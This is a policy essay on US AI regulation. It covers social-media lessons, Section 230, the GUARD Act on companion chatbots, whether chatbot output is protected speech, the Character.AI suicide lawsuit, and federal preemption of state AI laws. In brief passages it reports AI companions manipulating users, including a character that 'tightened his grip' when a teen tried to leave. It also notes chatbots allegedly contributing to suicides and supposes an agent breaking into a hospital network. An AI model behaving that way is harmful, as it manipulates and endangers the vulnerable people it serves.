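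Two of the best-known critics of social media have extended their criticism to AI. One is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who appeared in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. He calls the software that ranks social-media feeds humanity's "first contact" with AI, and generative AI the second. *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (Carrigan, 2023) describes the change as one from machines that select material to machines that create it. On this account, a feed is already a small example of misalignment, because companies designed it to maximise the time people spent on the app and it did so with side effects nobody intended.

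In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris also says that this narrow AI "went rogue", which is an overstatement. Facebook's engineers could change the ranking whenever they liked, and did. The company kept a system that made money. Feeds are a good example of a badly chosen objective, but they give little evidence about whether people could lose control of a machine.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused a rise in teenage depression and anxiety. He and his colleague Zach Rausch now warn about chatbots built to act as friends or partners. "We must not make the same mistake again," they wrote in their introduction to McLean's essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*. In a March 2026 lecture, Haidt predicted that AI would speed up the decline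 he blames on phones, as MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the "decline of humanity"* (2026) reported.

These people share a theory about timing. A new product is easiest to regulate while it is small, but at that stage few people see the harm. By the time they do, the company has a large lobbying budget and users who would be angry to lose the service. The theory could hold even if AI's harms differ from Instagram's, which is why it appeals to people with such different worries.

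The argument that Congress acted too late on social media is less persuasive as history. Congress did legislate early, passing Section 230 in 1996 and a law in 1998 that restricted the collection of data from children under 13, which is why most platforms set 13 as their minimum age. It is also hard to say what a well-timed law would have contained. In 2010 Instagram had only just launched and parents mostly feared that strangers would approach their children online, so a law written that year might have dealt thoroughly with that danger and ignored endless scrolling.

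### The AI immunity bill

A month after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal applied the lesson in a bill, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), which would have removed Section 230's protection against claims involving generative AI. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the U.S. Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

Senator Josh Hawley argued from the example of social media throughout. In his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), he said that technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" and that government protects them while they do it. His bill would only have let parents sue these companies on the same terms as any other company. It set no standards and created no agency. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, objected, and the bill lapsed when that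 Congress ended.

Two days before the vote, ten organisations had written to the Senate's leaders to oppose the bill. R Street Institute (2023) published the letter, which the ACLU, EFF and CDT also signed, along with free-market groups and the industry-funded Chamber of Progress. They objected mainly that the bill was too broad. It defined generative AI as any system that can produce new material from a prompt, which includes phone autocomplete, and it removed protection against any claim that "involves the use or provision" of such a system. A platform that suggested the next word to its users might therefore have become liable for everything those users posted.

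As an example of who might exploit that, the signatories cited a Texas legislator who in March 2023 had proposed letting people sue online services that gave residents access to information about obtaining an abortion. Section 230 would have blocked such suits, but under Hawley's bill any service that offered an AI tool, or used one to moderate posts, could have lost that defence. The obvious fix for this drafting problem was to limit the bill to material that the company's own AI had generated. But Hawley was trying to pass the bill without a committee having examined the text, and such haste worries people who draw the opposite lesson from social media.

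### The opposite lesson

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, is the most persistent of them. He thinks that people feared social media more than the evidence justified, and that this fear produced laws that suppress speech without protecting anyone. His standard example is FOSTA, the 2018 law on sex trafficking. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* calls it a near total failure that led to deaths. The claim is plausible, because sex workers had screened clients and warned each other on some of the websites that closed, but such deaths are hard to count. Andreessen reached a similar conclusion from his years on Facebook's board.

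Masnick applies the lesson to chatbots too. Hawley had cited a survey in which almost 30 percent of young people said they had used generative AI to cope with anxiety or other mental-health problems. Masnick replied that the Senate should improve mental healthcare, and that frightening AI companies with lawsuits would leave those teenagers with fewer places to turn for help. His argument assumes that the chatbots help more often than they harm, which nobody had shown in 2023. But he is right about the incentive, since a company that faces a lawsuit whenever a conversation about despair ends badly may stop its chatbot from discussing despair at all.

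He is equally critical of Haidt, whose policy proposals he considers worse than his data. Masnick has pointed out that even Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE and once wrote a book with Haidt, thinks the proposals violate the First Amendment. American judges have often agreed. About a dozen states restrict minors' use of social media, but federal courts have blocked most of those laws at least in part, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

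### How much harm social media has done

Whether Congress waited too long or panicked depends partly on how harmful social media is. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in March 2024. She wrote that researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She argued that studies following children over time tended to find that unhappy teenagers turned to social media, rather than that social media had made them unhappy.

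Haidt answered that he had collected experiments as well as correlations. He also said that other proposed causes, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, could not explain why teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries at about the same time, while economies were recovering. That is a fair objection to the financial crisis as a cause, but it doesn't show that phones are the cause.

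Researchers have still not settled the matter. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that reviews of reviews have found "only small associations" between social media use and mental health. Dobud, in *The Anxious Narrative*, considers the accumulated studies far less alarming than Haidt's book. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) now start with what they call the "product safety question" of whether the platforms are reasonably safe for children.

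That is a better question for a legislator than whether social media explains a whole generation's unhappiness. A product that seriously harmed one child in fifty and didn't affect the others would barely change the average, but no government would ignore a toy that did this. However, Haidt and Rausch also argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations, and the small average associations are a serious problem for that claim.

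Juries have been more willing than researchers to blame the companies. In late March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices aimed at children. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026) recounts that days later a California jury decided that Meta and YouTube had addicted a girl to their platforms. Jurors judge how a company behaved and what happened to a particular person, so they could be right about the girl even if Odgers is right about teenagers in general. In the argument about AI, the verdicts support the free-market view that existing law can deal with harmful products without a new regulator. But they also support the case for acting earlier, because Instagram was more than fifteen years old by the time of the verdicts and a child who joined in its first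 year would have been an adult.

Australia has tried a more drastic remedy. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online-safety regulator surveyed families just before the law took effect and went back to about 1,000 parents and children three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and an accompanying statement give these results for children aged 10 to 15 and their parents:

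| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and they used messaging apps and video games more often. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Similarly, University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports that in a smaller study of 408 adolescents, more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. In June the government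 said it would double the maximum penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026).

Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, considers Australia's social media law a success. Its article *Australia's Social Media Policy Is Succeeding* points out that the law restricts accounts, not viewing, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. It cites falls in account ownership of 30 to 36 percent on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. The overall fall is smaller, about a fifth, because a child who loses one account may keep another. Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein, who wrote the Education Next article and want the law to work, accuse Haidt of changing the standard for success. He had promised that children would get back "countless hours" of childhood, and they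 think he should be judged on hours.

They are right about that, but three months is too short a time to call the law a failure, and eSafety says it is too early to judge the outcomes. The results also don't show that social media is harmless, because most children kept using it and the effects of stopping are still untested. The survey is better evidence for Kak's point about catching up, since a wealthy country passed a strict law with the support of two-thirds of parents, and after three months most of the children who had accounts still had one.

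### Where the comparison holds

Section 230's immunity for platforms is the part of social-media policy that applies least well to AI. The victim of a defamatory post can sue the user who wrote it. If a chatbot generates the same false claim, there may be no human author, so the victim would have nobody to sue if the company were immune.

Ron Wyden and the former Republican congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, do not think it covers chatbot output. Cox argues, as quoted in Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, that a company loses the statute's protection if it contributed to creating the content. The lawyer Jess Miers disagrees, because she considers a chatbot closer to a search engine, which arranges material that other people wrote. Some cases will be hard on either view, because a person and an AI tool both contribute to the content. The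 coalition's letter gives the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and uses an AI tool to produce a recording of them being sung.

If Wyden and Cox are right, AI companies start out exposed to ordinary lawsuits, roughly as platforms would have been if Congress had not passed Section 230 in 1996. In that case, Congress has not yet made the mistake with AI that Blumenthal says it made with social media. Legislators who want to avoid repeating Section 230 may only need not to pass a similar law for AI.

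AI companions are much closer to social media. They are products for teenagers, and many come from companies that earn more the longer a user stays. The feared harms also build up slowly. McLean, a former teacher who now develops AI for schools, cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion. She opened an account on Character.AI, a popular companion service, with a birth date that made her 13. She could still reach most of the characters it had offered her as an 18-year-old, including one that "tightened his grip" when she tried to leave.

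McLean mentions a four-week trial with 981 adults in which heavier users of chatbots were lonelier and saw less of other people. But the participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. Odgers raised the same problem about social media.

Social media spread over more than a decade, and a government that disliked the results could change the rules, as Australia has done, even if it could not undo the harm to particular children. A catastrophe such as the release of an engineered pathogen would leave no time for that. This strengthens the case for acting early, but that case no longer rests on the experience of social media. The analogy is therefore most accurate for the harms that AI-risk advocates worry about least. For a catastrophe, Hawley's comparison with the atom bomb is better, and governments treated nuclear weapons as dangerous from the start.

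Masnick's lesson also applies more strongly to forecasts. Billions of people have used social media, and after hundreds of studies researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. A legislator who distrusts the evidence against Instagram therefore has at least as much reason to distrust an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. But if a harm would be irreversible, it makes no sense to wait until it can be measured.

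Testing before release is a partial solution. Researchers can test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before its release, whereas they couldn't have measured the effects of ten years of Instagram on a child in advance. Such tests don't show how likely anyone is to use those capabilities, however. The testing, disclosure and access for researchers that Blumenthal asked for in 2023 would have been useful with social media whoever was right about the harm, because they would have produced the evidence that Haidt and Odgers lacked. Someone who accepts Masnick's account of the past could support these measures for AI, provided they didn't become a way of controlling the models' output.

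### Do views on social media predict views on AI?

If regulating social media and regulating AI were a single political issue, people would take the same side on both. The table compares the public records of eleven politicians, organisations and executives. A match means that they have mostly supported binding rules in both areas or mostly opposed them in both.

| | Social media | AI | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
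| Josh Hawley | Voted for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA); wants Section 230 repealed | Wrote the evaluation bill and the AI immunity bill | Yes |
| Marsha Blackburn | Co-wrote KOSA | Led the amendment that removed the moratorium | Yes |
| Ed Markey | Wrote the 1998 children's privacy law; voted for KOSA | Wrote the AI Civil Rights Act | Yes |
| R Street | Criticises KOSA | Opposed the AI immunity bill; backed the moratorium | Yes |
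| NetChoice | Opposes KOSA; sues states over their laws | Opposed the AI immunity bill; backed the moratorium | Yes |
| Ron Wyden | Voted against FOSTA and KOSA | Wrote a bill to make companies assess automated decisions | No |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Opposed KOSA and the TikTok bill | Wants to halt data centres until Congress regulates AI | No |
| Ted Cruz | Voted for FOSTA and KOSA; co-wrote a bill to keep under-13s off social media | Blocked the AI immunity bill; promoted the moratorium | No |
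| EFF | Opposes KOSA and age checks | Opposes several AI bills, but also the moratorium; wants limits on biased decisions | Mixed |
| Elon Musk | Backed KOSA; his company X sued California over moderation reports | Backed SB 1047; his AI company sued California over training-data disclosure | Mixed |
| Rand Paul | Voted against FOSTA and KOSA | Little record beyond the 99–1 vote against the moratorium | Unclear |

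That makes five matches, three exceptions and three cases that are neither. The sample is small and not random, and choosing different names would change the count. Adding Bernie Sanders, for example, would produce another match. Still, the sample suggests that a position on KOSA is only a rough guide to a position on AI.

One exception, Cruz, explained why he treats AI differently. When Cruz blocked Hawley's bill, Hawley reminded him that he had once recommended letting people sue technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz said he was still "quite open" to holding companies liable if they harm children or censor users, but he didn't want to let lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company for AI". He said that American AI start-ups had attracted $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the Chinese total, and that he wanted the United States to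 keep its lead.

So Cruz wants to punish the large platforms for what they have done, and to protect the young AI industry in a race with China. This distinction is hard to apply to Google and Meta, which belong to both industries. Cruz does support some rules on AI. He co-wrote the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. He is therefore an exception mainly on general regulation of AI, and much less so on harm to particular victims.

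Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez are exceptions in the other direction, for a different reason. They objected to KOSA because of what a hostile administration might do with power over speech. A rule on hiring software or a limit on data centres gives officials much less of that power, so neither has had to change principles to support one.

The wording of a bill can also make the two issues look more alike than they are. EFF, the ACLU and R Street all opposed the AI immunity bill, as did NetChoice, whose general counsel said it would endanger autocorrect and search engines. The bill would have changed the liability of almost every website, which made it close to a social-media bill, and its opponents were much the same groups that oppose KOSA. These four groups split on the moratorium, which EFF and the ACLU opposed while R Street and NetChoice supported it.

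Large majorities of the public favour rules in both areas. Winsor cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters in contested districts and states thought it important for the next Congress to set stricter safety standards for big technology companies. Such figures do not show whether one opinion leads to the other. Suppose 80 percent of voters want tougher rules for AI and 80 percent want stronger protections on social media. At least 60 percent must then want both, and 64 percent would if the two opinions were unrelated. To find a connection, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both and check whether those who oppose rules for social media are more likely than others to oppose them for AI. Even then, a general distrust of big companies could explain both answers.

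## Is what a chatbot says protected speech?

Legislators have mostly responded to companion chatbots with measures they had already tried on social media, such as age checks, bans for minors and liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Opponents argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. If courts agree, the ruling would affect far more than children's products, because some laws against catastrophic AI risk also concern what a model may tell people.

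### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with the Republican Katie Britt and the Democrats Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. The first version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), would have required every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age, for instance with a government ID. A typed birth date would not have been enough, and companies would have had to recheck ages periodically. Minors could not have used an "AI companion", even with a parent's permission. Every chatbot would have had to remind users every 30 minutes that it was not human. Companies would have faced fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encouraged suicide or risked drawing minors into sexual conduct.

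The bill defined a companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction. This definition might have covered a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since many people confide in it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, despite what Hawley described to Fox News in *Hawley champions GUARD Act* as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Under the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), only people who want to use a companion would have to prove they are adults, and they could do so through a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store. A chatbot now counts as a companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also shows affection, deals with the user's emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona, such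 as a fictional character. The 30-minute reminder is gone, but chatbots would still have to identify themselves as AI at the start of each conversation. The suicide offence now covers only chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors. The maximum fine rose to $250,000.

The GUARD Act reached the Senate's calendar on 11 May with 20 sponsors, 13 Democrats and seven Republicans, but it does not appear to have had a floor vote. The sponsors include Mike Lee, who had voted against the Kids Online Safety Act because he feared political censorship by the FTC. The GUARD Act relies instead on the attorney general, whose office is about as political as the FTC, but its prohibitions are more specific. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote, according to Representative Foushee's office (2026). Another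 Senate committee approved competing proposals on children and chatbots in August.

### What its opponents share

The best-known opponents are EFF, FIRE, R Street, NetChoice and the Reason Foundation. FIRE has mainly argued against state bills with similar provisions. All five think age checks threaten privacy or anonymity and that the restrictions violate the First Amendment. All except FIRE also stress that parents should decide which chatbots their children use. Their other objections reflect their different politics.

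| Opponent | Objection of its own | What it wants instead |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | Shuts out people who avoid identifying themselves, such as abuse survivors, and favours the largest companies | Privacy law for everyone and action against particular offenders |
| FIRE | Makes developers repeat messages written by the government | Enforcement of existing law on fraud, defamation and similar harms |
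| R Street | Deprives teenagers of a tool for learning and future work | Education about AI for parents and pupils |
| Reason Foundation | Lets states add stricter rules and gives careful developers no protection from liability | A single federal standard |
| NetChoice | Penalises a chatbot's tone and the emotional connection users perceive | Decisions by parents |

Some of these groups exaggerate the privacy threat. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* warns of a "national identity database", and NetChoice (2026) told senators that government bureaucrats would sift through the data. Neither version of the bill creates a central database, and both forbid companies to share or sell what they collect for age checks. But a data breach is a real risk, because each company or its contractor would hold sensitive records for a time and collect them again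 for repeated checks.

The amendment addressed some objections better than others. NetChoice had warned that an airline or fast-food restaurant with a chat feature would have to check its customers' ages. Both versions exempt chatbots that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, but a restaurant's ordering service built on a general model might not qualify. Under the new text, such a service would need age checks only if it also behaved like a companion. EFF acknowledges the improvement but still worries about customer-service bots that respond sympathetically to frustration. It also describes a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The parent might have to pass an age check, and the child still couldn't legally use a storyteller that met the bill's definition, because the bill has no exception for parental consent.

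R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* objects on constitutional grounds that the bill's ban on AI companions for minors would keep them from a great deal of lawful speech, and that the government has less restrictive ways to protect them. NetChoice cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The bill's supporters can cite *Paxton*, the age-verification ruling, but that case concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see. The GUARD Act's ban on sexual conversations with minors is therefore easier to defend than its ban on companions, whose conversations are mostly lawful for a 16-year-old to read.

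### Developers, users and the machine between them

FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* argues that a chatbot's output is protected because its developers and users have rights, though the chatbot itself has none. Developers make expressive choices when they design a chatbot, and users express themselves when they word a prompt and are entitled to receive the answer. FIRE applies this argument to a New York bill that would fine companies if a "misleading" or "harmful" reply led to demonstrable harm. A state generally can't punish a newspaper because an article misled a reader who then came to harm, and FIRE sees no reason why it should have that power over a chatbot.

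The argument that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech resembles *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's arrangement of posts as expression. But an editor chooses the articles, whereas nobody at an AI company has read a particular answer before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, questioned whether a platform would still be expressing itself if it left decisions about posts to an AI tool. The slogan "code is speech" doesn't resolve this, because it concerns a program that a person wrote, not what the program later produces.

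TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model's output should not count as speech because statistical methods produce it without human intent, and noted that copyright law also denies protection to material without a human author. But copyright exists to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects audiences. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. The half of FIRE's argument about users is therefore much stronger than the other half.

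FIRE also makes a good argument against denying all protection. If a chatbot's answers were not speech, Congress could forbid chatbots to criticise the president, and nobody could challenge the ban under the First Amendment.

The opposing view is that a chatbot is a product, and the company behind it should pay if a defect injures someone. American courts have long had to distinguish products from ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two readers relied on it and nearly died. The court said product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A chatbot can resemble both the encyclopedia and the chart in the same conversation.

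### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major test of these arguments involved Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October, with claims including negligence and defective design. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the First Amendment had blocked similar suits over films, music and games.

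On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the Free Speech Center reported that she added the words "at this stage". She wanted the company to explain how a chatbot resembled the media that courts already protect, rather than just say that it did. But she ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

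On liability, Conway treated the app as a product only for some purposes. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her distinction between defects in the app, which Garcia could sue over, and "ideas or expressions within the app". A failure to check ages might be such a defect, while a character's remark about suicide looks more like an expression. Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act rely on a similar distinction between a platform's design and its users' posts. It is harder to draw for a chatbot, because training the model is part of designing it and also shapes every sentence it produces.

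Conway had declined to decide the main question before hearing evidence, and her answer would not have bound other judges. Both sides still read more into the order than she had written. The Tech Justice Law Project welcomed it as a finding that the First Amendment "does not apply here". FIRE feared that later courts would follow it by default, as they had followed an early ruling on Section 230. It supported the company's request for an immediate appeal and warned in its brief that delay would discourage lawful expression.

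The judge never had to decide the question, because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

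Other lawsuits have left the question unresolved. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother and himself, but the dispute was over whether related state cases should go first, not over speech (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). A month later Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product-liability claims do not suit a chatbot's changing answers (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). A federal court has struck down a California law on election deepfakes, but that case involved a person who had used AI to make a parody and chosen to publish it.

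If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, AEI expects most injury claims to fail unless the victim can meet the very strict test for incitement to violence. The product-liability bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin could settle whether an AI system counts as a product under federal law, but not whether the Constitution protects its output, because Congress can't reduce First Amendment protection by redefining speech as a product.

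### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that limits federal agencies to ideologically neutral models. The order tested whether people who oppose government control of chatbots would still object when they liked the government's aims. Under it, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks the terms may lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

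The government has more freedom when it buys chatbots than when it regulates them. An agency may refuse to buy a chatbot that lectures its staff, just as it may choose its own training manuals. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not require health organisations to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the requirement affected what they said outside the funded programme. The order is therefore probably lawful if it affects only the models that agencies use, but it would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if officials used contracts to change the models that companies sell to everybody else.

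David Sacks could reconcile his support for the order with his warnings about "Orwellian AI" by arguing that the government, as a customer, can choose which models it buys, but he would have to accept a Democratic president's decision to buy only models that promoted diversity. EFF has been more consistent, since it criticised the order and opposes the GUARD Act.

Senator Ed Markey called the order unconstitutional and urged AI companies to resist it. He had voted for the Kids Online Safety Act despite warnings that a hostile administration could use it against speech. Progressives had also supported federal purchasing conditions under President Biden, whose administration told agencies to check certain AI systems for discrimination. Those checks mainly covered decisions the government has to make fairly, such as who receives a benefit, so they raised less of a speech problem than a rule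 about opinions in a model's output.

Missouri's record is the hardest to defend. In *Murthy*, the state argued that federal officials violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms over posts. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from four technology companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He threatened private companies over an opinion and couldn't claim to be acting as their customer.

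### Safety tests, incident reports and published plans

Among the main measures on catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill would require them to submit models for testing. These measures don't dictate what a chatbot says about politicians, but the First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) objects that mandatory labels and disclaimers turn developers into "government mouthpieces", and raises similar concerns about broad AI laws that compel disclosures.

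A developer could extend this argument to safety plans. A company that thinks loss of control is science fiction would have to publish an account of how it manages that danger, which critics could then use against it. Two rulings from 2024 would help such a company. A federal appeals court sided with X against California's law on moderation reports because the law made platforms state their views on contested categories such as hate speech. The same court blocked California's requirement that online services assess and report how they might expose children to harmful content, because it thought the state was using the reports to make companies censor lawful material.

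The usual answer comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court let the state require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided the duty was reasonable and not too burdensome. Medical device manufacturers must report serious injuries, and public companies must describe the main risks to their business every year, including those that may never materialise. On this view, a report that a model helped testers plan a biological attack is closer to a device maker's injury report than to an opinion about hate speech.

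That answer is convincing for incident reports and test results. It is less certain for a published plan, which mixes facts with predictions, though a law that lets the developer describe its own approach is legally safer than one that prescribes the developer's conclusions. Similarly, the GUARD Act would require every chatbot to disclose that it is AI, which is a fact, but also to state that it does not provide psychological services, which some developers might dispute.

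Many opponents of age checks accept some disclosure. Instead of the GUARD Act, EFF asked Congress for policies that provide transparency. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) rejects blanket bans and age verification but recommends transparency.

A requirement to run a safety test does not by itself restrict speech, but letting officials block a model because of the information it can give raises a free-speech problem. Such a rule would resemble the licensing of encryption software that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.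 Federal law already makes it a crime to teach somebody to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use it for violence. A developer usually has no such intent or knowledge, so a law requiring models to withhold those instructions would need a different basis. The government would have a compelling reason for such a law, but would still have to write it narrowly enough that models could discuss ordinary chemistry and biology.

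The speech argument offers much less protection to AI agents that act on their own. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network does so by writing text commands, but so does a human hacker, and the First Amendment has never protected such break-ins.

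## Should the states or Washington regulate AI?

The First Amendment limits Congress and the state legislatures equally, so it doesn't settle which of them should write AI law. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois each had one. Federal preemption could therefore remove most of the binding American rules on catastrophic risk.

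If Congress sets national rules, they can be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling bars states from adding their own rules, as a 1978 law does for airline fares.

### One national rule or fifty state rules

The main argument for a national rule, made by free-market institutes, is that developers would otherwise build every model to suit the strictest large state. California's legislators would then have power over people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. The federal government also has information that the states lack, and only it can check a model's output about nuclear weapons against classified designs.

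So far, state laws on catastrophic risk are too similar to create much of a patchwork. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Rules on chatbots and hiring software vary more, and a developer could face state definitions that are hard to reconcile.

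Defenders of state law answer that Congress has offered no national alternative. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Similarly, when Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

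States also have long experience of protecting consumers and children, and they can learn from each other's mistakes. Learning from mistakes helps less with catastrophic risk, since an engineered pathogen would spread even to states with better laws. For frontier models, a national rule is probably better in principle. That justifies replacing state laws with a federal one, but not cancelling them while Congress is still deciding.

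### Federalism against free markets

American conservatives have generally favoured both free markets and federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. They seldom had to choose between them, because Washington was usually the more active regulator and leaving a matter to the states meant less regulation of business. With AI, the states are regulating, so conservatives who want the industry left alone now need Washington to overrule them, including Republican states. Those who defend the states' powers have to accept California's laws as well as those of Texas.

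Ted Cruz and most free-market institutes put free markets ahead of the states' power to regulate AI. They also have a constitutional argument, since the framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop states from obstructing trade with each other. Populist conservatives, who already wanted tech companies restrained, sided with the states.

Progressives face a milder version of the problem. They spent decades asking Washington to overrule states on civil rights and now defend the states' right to legislate on AI. They can answer that federal civil-rights laws mostly set minimum protections that states can exceed, and that most progressives want the same for AI.

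### The moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's 2025 package of tax and spending measures. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Democrats could have blocked a separate moratorium bill in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

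Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package. In early June she said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. According to Transformer, she called it "a violation of state rights" and said she would have voted no. The margin was so small that her vote alone could have defeated the package, although party leaders might have found another vote among the absent members. Many opponents had been just as slow to notice the provision, and the campaign against it gathered strength only after the House vote.

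Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state wanting a share of new federal broadband funds would have to suspend its AI laws. That made the provision nominally voluntary, but it did not satisfy Republican governors. Late in June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors, together well over half of the country's total, wrote to congressional leaders. They supported the package and Trump's aim of "American AI dominance", and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens.

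Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children's safety and people's voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies an argument against almost any strict rule. Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal about a day after it became public. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, then proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the early hours of 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

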